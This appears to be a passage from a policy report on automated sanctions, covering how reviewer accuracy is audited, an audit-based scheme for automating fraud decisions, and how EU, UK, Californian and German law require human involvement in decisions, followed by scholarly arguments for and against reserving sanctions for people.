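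Planted test cases can distinguish a careful reviewer from a careless one. For example, if a supervisor adds 20 fictitious files with false flags to the queue, the careless reviewer upholds all of them. But staff may recognise the fakes, or the fakes may be easier than real cases. Twenty files is also a small sample, so a reviewer who correctly closes 18 of them might have a true success rate anywhere between about 68% and 99%.

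Very short review times are a warning, because nobody can read a forty-page file in thirty seconds. Average times hide these short reviews. An officer who spends thirty seconds on half of her files and nineteen and a half minutes on the others averages ten minutes. If managers set a minimum time, staff can meet it by leaving a file open without reading it.

A high rate of agreement between independent reviewers sounds reassuring, but two people who each uphold 95% of flags at random will agree 90.5% of the time. Statisticians correct for this with Cohen's kappa:

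kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa measures how much two reviewers agree beyond what chance would produce. It is about zero when the reviewers decide at random and one when they agree perfectly. A high kappa doesn't prove that the reviewers are right, since both may have relied on the same faulty payroll entry.

Random audits come closest to measuring accuracy. The office draws a sample of finished cases, and someone who hasn't seen the first decision reinvestigates each one, with new evidence where possible. The sample should include both upheld and closed flags. If the office audits only closed flags, its staff will learn that nobody checks for wrongful fines, and they will close fewer flags.

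In the earlier example, the officer upheld 1,350 flags, 495 of them false. An audit of 100 upheld flags would find about 37 mistakes, enough to make the problem obvious. But if only 1% of the upheld flags were false, an audit of 100 would have more than a one in three chance of finding none. The auditor may also miss mistakes, since they may know no more than the officer did.

Reversal rates by group, which are meant to reveal discrimination, can hide it. Suppose two groups each receive 1,000 fines, of which 100 are wrong in the first group and 200 in the second. In the first group, 100 people appeal and 50 of the wrongly fined win. In the second, where fewer people know how to appeal, 40 appeal and 20 win. Both groups have a reversal rate of 50%, although the second has twice as many wrongful fines. A random audit of each group's fines would show the difference if the samples were large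 enough.

### Audits as a condition for automation

Audits can also determine which cases an institution may leave to software. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (Deng, 2026) proposes such a scheme for payments. Software gives each payment a fraud score. The software automatically approves payments with low scores and blocks those with high scores, and analysts review the rest. Audits determine how wide the automatic score ranges may be.

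A manager sets error limits. For example, at most 2% of automatically approved payments may be fraudulent, and at most 5% of automatically blocked payments may be legitimate. The firm then audits a random share of all payments, including those the software handles alone. Without these audits, the firm would learn mainly about payments that had already looked suspicious.

Audit results, or labels, arrive late because investigations and customer disputes take time. For each possible band, the firm calculates a cautious upper estimate of the error rate from the audits with known results, then adds an allowance for how much the rate may have risen since then. If the total is within the limit, the firm may automate the band. Otherwise analysts keep reviewing those payments.

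In the best case, the audits find no errors at all. The number needed is then at least

n = ln(δ) ÷ ln(1 − (α − ρ))

where α is the error limit, ρ the allowance for change and δ the accepted risk of wrongly approving the band. For one test with δ at 5% and a limit of 2%, the firm needs 149 audits if it makes no allowance, and 299 if the allowance uses up half of the limit. With a limit of 0.1% and no allowance, it needs 2,995. Deng's method demands more than this because it tests many bands repeatedly.

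The allowance has to rest partly on an assumption about how fast the error rate changes, because Deng proves that old audit results and current scores can't guarantee today's rate without one. The firm's records might look exactly the same whether or not criminals changed their methods yesterday.

Deng tested the scheme on three public datasets, assuming that error rates didn't rise at all:

| Dataset | Audit rate | Automated | Reviewed by people | Fraud among approved cases (limit) |
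|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online payments | 10% | 84.4% | 24.1% | 1.38% (2%) |
| Card payments | 20% | 67.4% | 46.0% | 0.013% (0.1%) |
| Bitcoin transactions | 30% | 81.3% | 43.1% | 1.93% (2%) |

The shares add up to more than 100% because people also audited some of the automated cases. In the Bitcoin data, these audits made up more than half of the review work.

A moderate audit rate is therefore best. In one comparison using the online payments data, people reviewed 27.0% of cases at a 5% audit rate, because there was too little evidence to automate more. They reviewed 23.2% at a 10% rate and 37.6% at a 30% rate, where the audits themselves added work. In the Bitcoin data, with a 20% audit rate, receiving labels seven periods late cut automation from 75.3% to 42.4%.

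The audits supported automatic blocking only in the Bitcoin data. For both kinds of payment, a person would still have had to review every block. A benefits office could copy only the other two bands, with software closing the flags that audits had shown to be nearly always false and officers deciding the rest. If the software closed a flag by mistake, a breach would be missed, but nobody would be punished as a result.

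The high automation rates depend heavily on assuming that fraud doesn't get worse. When Deng allowed the error rate to rise by 2.5% of the limit in each period (a day for the online payments, an hour for the card payments), automation fell to 5.4% for both kinds of payment and 59.5% for Bitcoin. Because criminals adapt, a bank would struggle to defend the assumption that the error rate won't rise at all.

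A further test used synthetic applications for bank accounts. Deng had specified in advance that an allowance of 10% of the limit per month should send every case back to human review. Instead, about 99% stayed automated and all ten runs failed, because the audit results were recent enough that the allowance used up only a small part of the limit. Deng concludes that no single rate of change can trigger a return to human review in every setting.

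The tests also don't show that the extra caution was worthwhile. A simpler policy, which set the thresholds once from earlier audits, also stayed within the error limit, and it automated 88.6% of the card payments with a review workload of 29.1%. Deng's scheme might do better when fraud changes suddenly, but that would need testing.

The public data contained no audits or delays, so Deng simulated both. Each simulated audit revealed the dataset's label, but real auditors make mistakes. If they tend to miss the same frauds as the software, the measured error rate will be too low and the firm will automate too much.

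## Laws that reserve sanctions for a human decision

Under Deng's scheme, a firm may let software block payments once its audits support this. In Europe, and soon in California, some sanctions require a human decision no matter how good the audits are. The laws differ mostly in whether a person must act before the sanction, after a complaint, or only if the software finds something odd.

### Platform workers in the EU

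The strictest rule, Article 10(5) of the Platform Work Directive (European Parliament and Council, *Directive (EU) 2024/2831*, 2024), protects people who find work through apps, such as couriers and drivers. Any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account, and any other decision that harms the worker equally, "shall be taken by a human being". The article has no exception for consent or obvious fraud. It also covers the genuinely self-employed, which matters because platforms typically treat their workers as freelancers.

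Because the rule covers suspensions, it applies to provisional measures as well as penalties. Suppose a passenger reports at three in the morning that her driver is drunk. The platform can't let software lock his account overnight, so it needs someone on duty who can decide.

The directive is less clear about how much this person has to do. Under Article 10(2), staff who oversee automated systems must have the competence, training and authority to override decisions, and the platform may not punish them for doing so. That protection might have helped the Polish job advisers whose managers discouraged changes. But Article 10(5) doesn't repeat these requirements for the person who closes an account. A platform might therefore claim to comply if an untrained employee approves 400 account closures a day. A court would probably reject this claim by reading the requirements of Article 10(2) into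 Article 10(5).

Under Article 11, the platform must give written reasons no later than the day a suspension takes effect, and it must answer a request for review within two weeks. The article doesn't require a reviewer who had no part in the original decision, although its heading is "Human review". The platform has two weeks from adopting a decision to correct it if it infringed the worker's rights, so, read literally, the deadline has already passed for a worker who complains in the third week. If a correction is impossible, the platform owes compensation. Data protection authorities can impose fines up to the GDPR's upper limit of €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

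A directive takes effect through national laws, and governments had until 2 December 2026 to pass them. Stawiska (2026) reported in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery* that all but four missed the deadline. 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026) names the four as Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia, and adds that Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had met parts of the directive. Two days before the deadline, Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026) had listed only three countries, omitting Lithuania.

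The remaining countries are at very different stages. Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, estimated that about half of those without a law were debating one. The Czech government published a draft whose main provisions it expected to take effect on 1 January 2027 (Szabová, *Czech Republic progresses implementation of the Platform Work Directive*, 2026). Germany had no draft by late September, although the upper house of its parliament had just asked for one (Eurofound, *Germany advances transposition of the EU Platform Work Directive*, 2026). Two months later, Human Rights Watch still listed Germany among eight countries without a draft.

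The European Commission can take governments to court when they are late in turning a directive into national law. The EU's Court of Justice fined Germany €34 million in 2025 for a similar delay over a directive on whistle-blowers. But an individual generally can't enforce a directive against a private company before it becomes national law, so a courier in Berlin whose account closes tomorrow has to rely on the older and weaker rule in the GDPR.

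### Dismissals in California

California's Senate Bill 947, nicknamed the No Robo Bosses Act, became law on 30 September 2026 and takes effect on 1 July 2027. Under the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), an employer "shall not rely solely" on an automated decision system when disciplining or dismissing an employee. An employer that relies primarily on the system's output must have a person corroborate the decision. If that person can't do so, or finds the output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use the output.

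This resembles the rule many universities have for AI-writing detectors, but the Act's standard for corroboration is looser. The reviewer may use independent material, such as witness interviews and personnel files, or just the data that produced the output. Suppose a broken badge reader causes attendance software to report that a nurse missed six shifts she had worked. A reviewer who finds the same six gaps in the badge records has corroborated the report under the Act and can confirm the dismissal, even though the software relied on those same records.

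The corroboration duty also applies only when an employer relies "primarily" on the automated system. The National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* points out that the Act does not define this word. An employer could say that the score was one factor among several and skip the check. The Act makes this argument riskier by shifting the burden of proof. Once someone shows that the employer used such a system, the employer must prove either that it did not primarily rely on it or that it followed the rules.

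An employer that relies primarily on such a system to discipline or dismiss an employee must give her a separate written notice. The notice must disclose this reliance, confirm that a human corroborated the output, and name someone to contact. The employee can also ask for a description of the data about her that the system used. These rights would help the nurse, since she may be the only person who knows about the broken reader.

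The governor had vetoed a broader bill in 2025 that, according to The National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*, would also have covered independent contractors, hiring and promotions. California treats most app-based drivers as contractors, so the new law probably leaves out the people the EU directive was written for. The successive summaries in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show that legislators replaced "worker" with "employee" and removed account deactivations from the main rules, though the section on enforcement still mentions a "deactivation decision".

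Legislators also removed a provision that would have let workers sue for damages themselves. Only the state's Labor Commissioner or a public prosecutor can bring a case. The civil penalty is $500 per violation, though a court can award more, including punitive damages. An employer and a union can opt out through a collective agreement that explicitly waives the Act and contains its own protection from algorithmic management.

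### The GDPR's qualified prohibition

For most other institutions in the EU, the main rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. A fine has legal effects. Losing an online account may be significant enough if the owner earns her living through it.

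An institution may automate a decision only if this is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Where it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

Article 22 does not expressly attach those rights to the exception for laws, which is the one that benefit agencies and tax offices are likely to use. The authorising law must contain suitable safeguards, but the legislature chooses them. The regulation's preamble does mention human intervention as a safeguard, and it also gives the monitoring of fraud and tax evasion as a purpose for which a law might allow automated decisions. The Netherlands, for example, permits them without profiling where a legal obligation or a public task makes them necessary. A parliament can therefore authorise some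 automated sanctions, as long as it provides safeguards that satisfy the courts. (A separate EU directive has a similar rule for police and prosecutors.)

In December 2023, the Court of Justice ruled that a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave her a poor score. When she asked SCHUFA how it had worked out the score, the agency described its method only in outline and argued that the bank had made the decision. If only the bank's refusal had counted as a decision, the agency would have had no duty to explain the score, and the bank couldn't have explained it because it didn't know how the score worked.

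The ruling matters beyond credit. If a company sells fraud scores to a benefits office and officers fine nearly everyone with a high score, the company may have made an automated decision about each claimant, even though an officer signed every letter. The court did not specify how strong the reliance on a score must be. In SCHUFA's case, the German court had found that a poor score almost always led to a refusal. Queensland's camera reviewers, who reject nearly all flags, clearly don't rely on the software that strongly. Allegheny's hotline workers, who followed the mandatory label in most but not all cases, are harder to classify.

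The court also read Article 22 as a prohibition that applies whether or not the person invokes it. This helps people who never find out that software was involved.

In February 2025, the court added a duty to explain. An Austrian woman had been unable to get a mobile phone contract costing about ten euros a month because of her credit score. The court held that the company that scored her had to explain intelligibly the procedure and principles it had actually applied to her data, and that a formula alone would not be enough. If the company claims a trade secret, it must show the information to a court or regulator, which decides how much she may see.

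The Commission proposed to loosen Article 22 in its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law that it presented on 19 November 2025. The new wording would have listed the cases in which automated decisions are allowed, instead of starting from a right not to be subject to them. It would also have let a company call an automated decision "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have made it. Since a person nearly always could, this would have weakened the exception's main limit.

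EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed a draft by the Council, which represents the member states, because it appeared to drop the change to Article 22 of the GDPR (*Assessment of the first draft*, 2026). The Council agreed its negotiating position in October, according to its *Digital rulebook* (2026). The Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* lists no amendment to Article 22, but it is a summary, so the final text could still change the article. Negotiations have to wait for the European Parliament's position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. The original article applies until negotiations finish.

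### Uber, Ola and the symbolic human

Article 22 applies only to decisions that are solely automated, so a company can avoid it by involving a person. In cases that drivers brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola, Dutch courts considered how much that person has to do.

Uber had closed several drivers' accounts on suspicion of fraud. It said that software only raised the suspicion and that a specialist team in Kraków investigated and decided. A district court accepted this in 2021, but on 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal held that Uber had not shown that its employees' involvement amounted to much more than a symbolic act. Nobody had talked to the drivers before closing their accounts, and Uber had not explained the team's qualifications.

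The same court also ruled that Ola made automated decisions when it used software to deduct money from drivers' pay and when it gave each driver a fraud probability score. The deductions are a clear case of an automated sanction, because nobody considered the individual trip before the driver lost money.

The court ordered Uber to explain its decisions. In October 2023 the district court found that Uber had not done so adequately and ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties for the delay. The drivers had lost their accounts years earlier, and an explanation would not by itself restore their work.

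The appeal court looked for evidence of what the staff had done and expected the company to supply it. This fits guidelines that Europe's data protection authorities adopted in 2018, which require oversight to be more than "a token gesture". They also require the reviewer to consider all the relevant data and to have the authority and competence to change the decision.

These authorities settle much of the dispute over the benefits office's veto queue, in which fines go out unless an officer stops them. An officer who read Dana's file and let the fine proceed has considered the data, but one who never opened it has not made even a token gesture, so that fine would almost certainly count as solely automated. The authorities are less helpful when an officer opened the file for thirty seconds, because they set no minimum for how closely she must review it.

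### Britain's permission with safeguards

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which have applied since February 2026. The new articles generally allow significant automated decisions if the institution has certain safeguards in place, whereas Article 22 prohibited most of them unless an exception applied.

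The organisation must tell people about such automated decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. All of this can happen after the decision has taken effect. A British employer could therefore let software suspend people without pay and have a manager review only the cases of those who complain. Data protection law allows this if the safeguards work, although employment law may well prevent it. The weakness of this appeal-only arrangement is that most people don't appeal.

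Stricter rules remain for sensitive data, such as health records and ethnic origin. An institution may use these in a solely automated decision only with explicit consent, or if a contract or law requires the decision and there is also a substantial public interest. A company also can't automate a significant decision if it relies on one of the Act's new ready-made justifications for processing data, such as preventing crime. A shop using the crime-prevention justification to keep a list of suspected thieves would need a person to decide whom to ban.

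Article 22A puts the test of human involvement into statute for the first time. A decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. To judge this, an institution must consider, among other things, how far it reached the decision through profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict someone's behaviour. The more the decision rests on a fraud score, the harder it is to call the officer's involvement meaningful. A payroll match that only shows a payment may not be profiling.

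The Act does not define "meaningful", but Article 22D lets a minister make regulations listing cases in which human involvement counts or does not count as meaningful. A minister could use this power to exclude rubber-stamping, or to declare that a quick approval is enough.

The regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), fills part of the gap with its guidance on AI. The ICO expects reviewers to check the system's recommendation actively and not apply it routinely. They must have real influence on the decision and the authority to go against the recommendation. They should also weigh the recommendation against all the available data and any additional factors. These expectations are close to the European guidelines but go further by asking reviewers to consider factors beyond the data that the system used. In June 2025 the ICO announced plans to update its guidance on automated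 decisions and write a statutory code of practice.

The test could matter in cases like HMRC's Child Benefit suspensions, which staff imposed manually based on little more than a travel match. Under the ICO's approach, one could reasonably argue that nobody was meaningfully involved in the decisions. HMRC could answer that staff followed a lawful policy and that its managers had considered in advance what should happen after a match.

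### The EU AI Act and the conditions for oversight

For systems it classes as high-risk, the EU's AI Act requires working conditions in which a human could make a real decision, but it mostly doesn't reserve the decision for a human. The high-risk class includes many systems used in employment, education, policing and public benefits.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires companies that build high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can "effectively" oversee them. An overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, and disregard or reverse it. The article explicitly mentions automation bias and requires the design to help overseers stay aware of it. Article 26 requires institutions that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

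If an institution breaks these rules, authorities can fine it up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover. But neither article gives Dana a right to have a human decide her case. Article 86 may give her a right to an explanation of the system's role.

The main exception concerns remote biometric identification, such as finding a face from a street camera in a police database. Under Article 14(5), nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have "separately verified and confirmed" it. The word "separately" guards against one officer simply signing off on another's check. If EU or national lawmakers consider the requirement disproportionate, they can exempt police, border and asylum authorities, which are the most likely users.

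Two people also won't help much if both look only at the photographs, as Trevis Williams's case suggests. Article 26(10) addresses this better by barring police who search recorded footage from making a decision with an adverse legal effect based solely on the system's output, so they need something besides the match. Since February 2025, Article 5 has similarly prohibited the use of AI to assess the risk that someone will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. Police may still use AI to support a human assessment that already rests on objective facts linked to a crime.

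Many ordinary flags fall outside these rules. Checks of creditworthiness are high-risk, but the Act makes an exception for systems that detect financial fraud, which generally covers a bank's fraud filter. Systems that detect cheating during tests are high-risk, but it is doubtful that an AI-writing detector run on an essay written at home counts as one. The Act's definition of AI also excludes software that only carries out rules written by people, so it probably would not have included Robodebt's division of annual income by 26.

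The duties in Articles 14 and 26 were to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU amended the law to postpone them. The Society for Computers & Law gives 29 June as the date the amendments were adopted. The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 for most of the systems discussed here, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus On AI* reported in April that both the Council and the Parliament preferred these fixed dates to the Commission's proposal, which made the start date depend on certain conditions.

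### German tax returns

Under section 155(4) of Germany's Fiscal Code (*Abgabenordnung*), a tax office may assess a return entirely by computer unless there is reason for an official to handle the individual case. A flag therefore moves the return from automated processing to an official, whereas in Michigan it could lead to an automated finding of fraud.

Taxpayers can also give an official a legal reason to look at their return by writing in its free-text field, which is for anything that doesn't fit the form. If Dana's benefits office had offered such a field, she could have written "I was in hospital" before anyone considered a fine.

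Section 88(5) regulates the risk filter that picks out tax returns for closer inspection. Officials must examine the returns it selects and be able to select others themselves. They must also examine enough randomly chosen returns, which lets them see what the filter misses. The tax authorities have to check regularly whether the filter works. They may not publish details of it if this could endanger the lawful and uniform collection of tax, so outsiders can't easily check how it selects returns.

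Section 155(4) covers tax assessments, which are not sanctions, but it also extends to decisions connected with an assessment, which could include a surcharge for filing late. A surcharge triggered automatically by a missed filing date would be a fairly mild automated sanction. The taxpayer then has a month to object. Prosecution for tax evasion follows a separate procedure.

Germany's general law on administrative procedure sets a stricter test in section 35a: an authority may issue a decision fully automatically only if a law permits it and the authority has no discretion and no margin of judgement. The Australian cancellations of jobseekers' payments would have failed this test once parliament changed "must" to "may". The test is easy to apply when a statute uses such plain words, but harder when the need for judgement is implicit in a phrase like "reasonable excuse", which a programmer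 might turn into a checklist.

### The laws compared

| Law | What it covers | When a human must act | What counts as involvement | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Platform Work Directive, Art. 10(5) | Restricting, suspending or closing a platform worker's account, and similar harm | Before the decision takes effect | A human takes the decision; overseers need competence, training and authority | Written reasons, review within two weeks, correction or compensation, fines |
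| California SB 947, from July 2027 | Discipline and dismissal of employees | Before the employer uses an output it primarily relies on | Corroboration, possibly from the same data | Notice and data description; state enforcement, $500 per violation |
| GDPR, Art. 22 | Solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | Before the decision, unless an exception applies; then usually on request | More than a token gesture, by someone able to change the result | Explanation, challenge, compensation, fines |
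| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | The same kind of decision | On request, afterwards; before the decision for most uses of sensitive data | "Meaningful" involvement, considering the extent of profiling | Representations, human intervention, challenge; complaint to the regulator |
| EU AI Act, Arts. 14 and 26, mostly from December 2027 | High-risk AI systems | During use; before acting on a remote biometric match | Trained people able to override; two people for biometric matches, with exceptions | Fines, and in some cases an explanation |
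| German Fiscal Code, ss. 88 and 155 | Tax assessments and connected decisions | When the filter, chance, an official or the taxpayer selects the return | An official examines the case | Objection within a month, then the courts |

The Platform Work Directive appears to be the strongest of these laws, but most EU countries haven't put it into national law. In those countries, the Amsterdam court's reading of the GDPR may protect a platform worker better than the directive does.

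### Holds that fall outside the rules

Apart from the Platform Work Directive, the laws deal poorly with provisional measures. California's Act covers discipline and dismissal but doesn't define either term. An employer that sends a worker home during an investigation can say it hasn't disciplined her yet, even if the decision to send her home was automated and the investigation takes two months.

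The rules on automated decisions in the GDPR and its British successor cover a hold only if its effect is legal or similarly significant. In the Uber litigation, the district court held in 2021 that an automatic, temporary block following a fraud signal fell outside Article 22 because its effect didn't last. This is reasonable for a block of an hour or two. But a driver who rents his car by the week may owe the rent after three days without work, and nobody knows in advance how long a block will take to clear.

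These laws apply to decisions, but a hold can continue without anyone making a new one. When software freezes an account, the effect may at first be too small for Article 22 to apply, and by the time the owner has missed her rent, there may be no new decision for her to challenge. She can reasonably argue that the hold was significant from the start because it had no end date, since an institution that wants to treat a hold as minor should be able to say when it will end. She doesn't need this argument where the law sets a time limit, as the British rules on delayed payments do.

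### Approval in name only

A nominal review is also hard to prove. Dana can see the letter and the officer's name on it, but only the office's records show whether the officer opened her file. The laws differ in how far they correct for this. The Amsterdam court required Uber to prove its claim of human review, and California will require employers to show either that they did not rely primarily on the system or that they complied with the law. Elsewhere, a person may need a regulator's help to find out what went wrong.

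The notices could give false comfort. Every California employer that relies primarily on software will have to state that a human reviewed the decision and corroborated the output, and the statement will look the same whether the reviewer interviewed witnesses or clicked through a list. The Act does not require the notice to describe what the reviewer checked, although that description would be more useful to the employee and harder to fake.

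None of these laws sets a minimum time per case or a maximum caseload. The Platform Work Directive comes closest. It requires platforms to provide "sufficient human resources" for oversight but leaves them to work out how many people that is. To enforce this requirement, a regulator could start by calculating how much time reviewers have for each case. If a platform closes 9,000 accounts a month and two employees, each working 150 hours, approve the closures, they have about two minutes per account.

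A review can also satisfy most of these tests and still be wrong. Michigan's investigators may have read every file, but they often made the same error as the computer by averaging wages. A legal test of whether the investigator could have reached a different result might not have revealed this error, because someone also had to check whether the rule she was applying made sense.

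## Should automated sanctions be excluded? The arguments

The laws in the previous section differ on when a person has to act, and they rarely include reasons for requiring this. Excluding automated sanctions means that no penalty takes effect until a person has decided the individual case. Software could still raise flags, gather evidence and close cases. Most participants in this debate are legal scholars, and the two sides disagree less than their article titles suggest.

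### Breaches that need no judgement

Lawyers call a speed limit of 50 miles an hour a rule and a duty to drive at a reasonable speed a standard. Only the standard requires a decision-maker to weigh circumstances such as the road, the weather or a passenger in labour. In *Technological Due Process*, Citron (2008) argues that agencies should not automate standards. Software fixes the outcome for every set of facts in advance, so it can't allow for an excuse its programmers didn't foresee. If a law says that an official "may" impose a penalty, that is a sign that she has to decide whether to.

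Many sanctions depend on whether someone acted intentionally or had a good excuse, so this would rule out a lot of automation. But Citron doesn't want a general ban. She prefers software where consistency matters more than discretion, or where officials' prejudices are a bigger danger than their trust in computers.

Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, draws a different lesson from the same distinction. If the law has settled in advance which facts count, a driver's explanation of why she was doing 60 can't change the result, and a human reviewer adds little but expense. Huq is right about excuses, but the driver may instead say that the camera misread her number plate, or that she had sold the car in March. Somebody has to check these claims because they dispute whether she broke the rule at all.

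Automation can also change an institution's rules. Citron reports an account from Massachusetts in which IT specialists talked officials out of benefit policies that would have been difficult and expensive to program. Suppose Dana must report a new job within thirty days "unless she had good reason for the delay". An officer has to judge whether her reason was good, but software could apply the rule if that exception were removed. So when an institution says that a breach is too simple to need judgement, the rule may have been simplified to make it easier to automate.

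Huq's argument is also weaker for sanctions than for the predictions he mainly discusses, such as whom to release on bail. He imagines a laptop that shows a blue screen 90% of the time. Its absent owner believes the screen was blue at a given moment, and so does a friend who saw it then. Both are probably right, but only the friend would have believed something different if the screen had been red. A penalty based on the owner's kind of evidence can't deter anyone, because it falls on people whatever they do. In the earlier night-shift example, the nine honest workers would have gained nothing by being honest.

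Huq accepts that statistical evidence may be unsuitable for assigning blame and thinks machines are unsuitable for decisions with an ethical element. He still sees no individual right here, partly because deterrence is the state's interest, not the suspect's, and because software can also use evidence about individuals. He is right about software, since a photograph of the car is the same sort of evidence as the friend's. But a fraud score is closer to the owner's, and it is hard to see how either scholar could defend a penalty based on a score alone.

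### A hearing before the penalty

American courts require a hearing before an agency ends someone's Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. Citron found that systems in California and Texas had ended benefits without warning. A hearing beforehand improves accuracy and also prevents hardship, because a refund months later comes too late to buy the food someone needed.

A hearing protects people less if the hearing officer assumes that the computer is right. Citron therefore wants systems to record every fact and rule behind a decision, so that the officer has something to examine. She also criticizes the test that American courts use to decide how much procedure someone should get, from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), because it considers one claimant at a time. The court weighs what the person stands to lose, and how far an extra safeguard would reduce mistakes, against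 the safeguard's cost. Suppose an expert would charge $30,000 to find the fault in a program that cost one claimant $1,000. A court would probably refuse to require that expense. But if the same fault had cost 500 other people $1,000 each, finding it would be worth about half a million dollars, and the test leaves out nearly all of that.

Huq replies with a case he admits is troubling. An automated background check wrongly flagged Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, and kept her from getting housing assistance until one conscientious person looked into it. But Huq says a right to human review would also be used by people the software correctly refused, whom he calls the Elizabeth Taylors. Reviewers can't easily tell an Elizabeth from a Catherine, and wealth or education may be a better predictor of who appeals than innocence is. Each undeserving person who wins an appeal is a new error that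 harms someone else.

Suppose the software penalises 1,000 people, 100 of them innocent, and 60 of the innocent and 180 of the guilty ask for a hearing. If the reviewer clears 80% of the innocent and 30% of the guilty, she corrects 48 mistakes and makes 54 new ones. By a simple count of errors, the hearings make matters slightly worse. But this count treats clearing a guilty person as no less bad than punishing an innocent one. If a wrongful penalty is even twice as bad, the hearings are worth having. Huq points out that the standard of reasonable doubt allows some wrongful convictions. But it also allows many wrongful acquittals to avoid one wrongful conviction, so it hardly supports counting the two errors equally.

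His better argument is that an hour spent on Taylor's file helps Taylor, while an hour spent on the database may help everyone it confuses with somebody else. This is persuasive if the institution would really spend the hour on the database. Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, argue for both an individual right to contest automated decisions and regulation of whole systems. The two can help each other, since many successful challenges together are a good guide to where the database is wrong.

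### Who answers for the decision

Legislators give agencies power partly because agencies have expertise. Citron points out that a programmer who changes a rule while coding it has neither the expertise nor the authority. In *The Automated Administrative State*, Calo and Citron (2021) argue that agencies should adopt automated tools only when the tools strengthen the basis of the agency's legitimacy. For a person facing a penalty, this would at least require someone who can explain why the agency imposed it and whom a court or manager can question.

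Huq answers that automated decisions do have reasons, which designers supplied when they chose the data and the goal. Because those reasons are in the code, it may be harder for an official or a judge to replace them with better ones after the decision.

This would be an advantage if the code always contained the rules that somebody had chosen. According to Citron, programmers had altered more than 900 rules in Colorado's benefits system. She gives the example of a woman of sixty who loses her flat, stays with her sister for two weeks and then lives on the street. Federal law counts her as homeless, which can increase her food stamps. If the system decides otherwise, she can't tell whether a worker misunderstood the stay with her sister, a programmer excluded people who had stayed with relatives, or the decision depended on her answer when the system asked whether she was a "beggar", a question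 that no federal or state policy required.

An officer's signature wouldn't solve the accountability problem, because the officer who approves a fine in three minutes didn't buy the software or set its threshold, though she is easy to blame. The accountability argument is instead a reason to have a named senior official responsible for the whole system, which HMRC's Child Benefit programme lacked, and someone with enough time to explain an individual penalty.

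### Mistakes at scale

An officer who misunderstands a rule and handles forty files a week will mishandle 120 cases in three weeks, while software with the same error could penalise 50,000 people in that time. It may be some time before anyone notices, because each person sees only their own letter.

Huq replies that a central fault is also easier to repair. One change to the program corrects every later case, whereas a department of prejudiced officials has to improve one official at a time. But that change comes after the fault has harmed the first 50,000 people. Still, individual review is poor protection against this danger, as Michigan's investigators showed when they averaged wages just as the computer did.

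Slowness is often all that limits the damage a human system can do. Huq also considers the argument that automation makes a power cheaper to use, so an institution will use it more, and that a duty to involve a person limits this increase. He doubts that this justifies an individual right, because whether we want less enforcement depends on what the institution is enforcing. An institution could also limit the number of sanctions without having an officer approve each one. For example, it could let its software issue only 200 penalties a week until someone has reinvestigated a sample and found them sound. If that protects people as well as human approval does, the scale argument supports limiting the pace of automated sanctions rather than excluding them.

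### Judgement by a person

Some arguments for exclusion don't depend on automated systems making mistakes. In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, Solove and Matsumi (2023) argue that decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations. They object to the common claim that humans decide so badly that machines are bound to do better, because it ignores these considerations. A student facing expulsion may want someone to understand what she did and take responsibility for condemning her, even if the result would be the same.

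Huq points out that judgement by a person can be humiliating. In a busy welfare office, a claimant describes her failings to a powerful stranger who ranks her in a few minutes and may dislike her. He mentions a therapy chatbot that users find easier to talk to because they don't feel judged. He thinks the demand for a human might be little more than an aesthetic preference, which our children may not share. Cary Coglianese also suggests, in The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*, that the public may eventually ask for decisions by AI.

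They may be right about public taste. But a welfare claimant or a chatbot user is asking for help and would like to avoid being judged. Someone facing a sanction can't avoid judgement, because the sanction is itself a judgement, whether a person or a machine delivers it. People can also get used to treatment they had good reason to resent, so a change in taste wouldn't show that the institution owed them nothing.

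The 2021 chapter *Inalienable Due Process in an Age of AI* takes the firmest position. It argues that nobody should induce vulnerable people to give up basic rights because a calculation projects that they would be better off. On this view, a platform couldn't offer users a cheaper subscription in exchange for their consent to automated bans, and the GDPR's exception for explicit consent looks doubtful.

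Levesque (2024) uses the term "analog privilege" for the exceptions that already spare elites from automated treatment. In content moderation, for example, a select few get human review. The well connected widely share a preference for human decisions, which suggests that it is more than a matter of taste, though they may be hoping for leniency more than respect.

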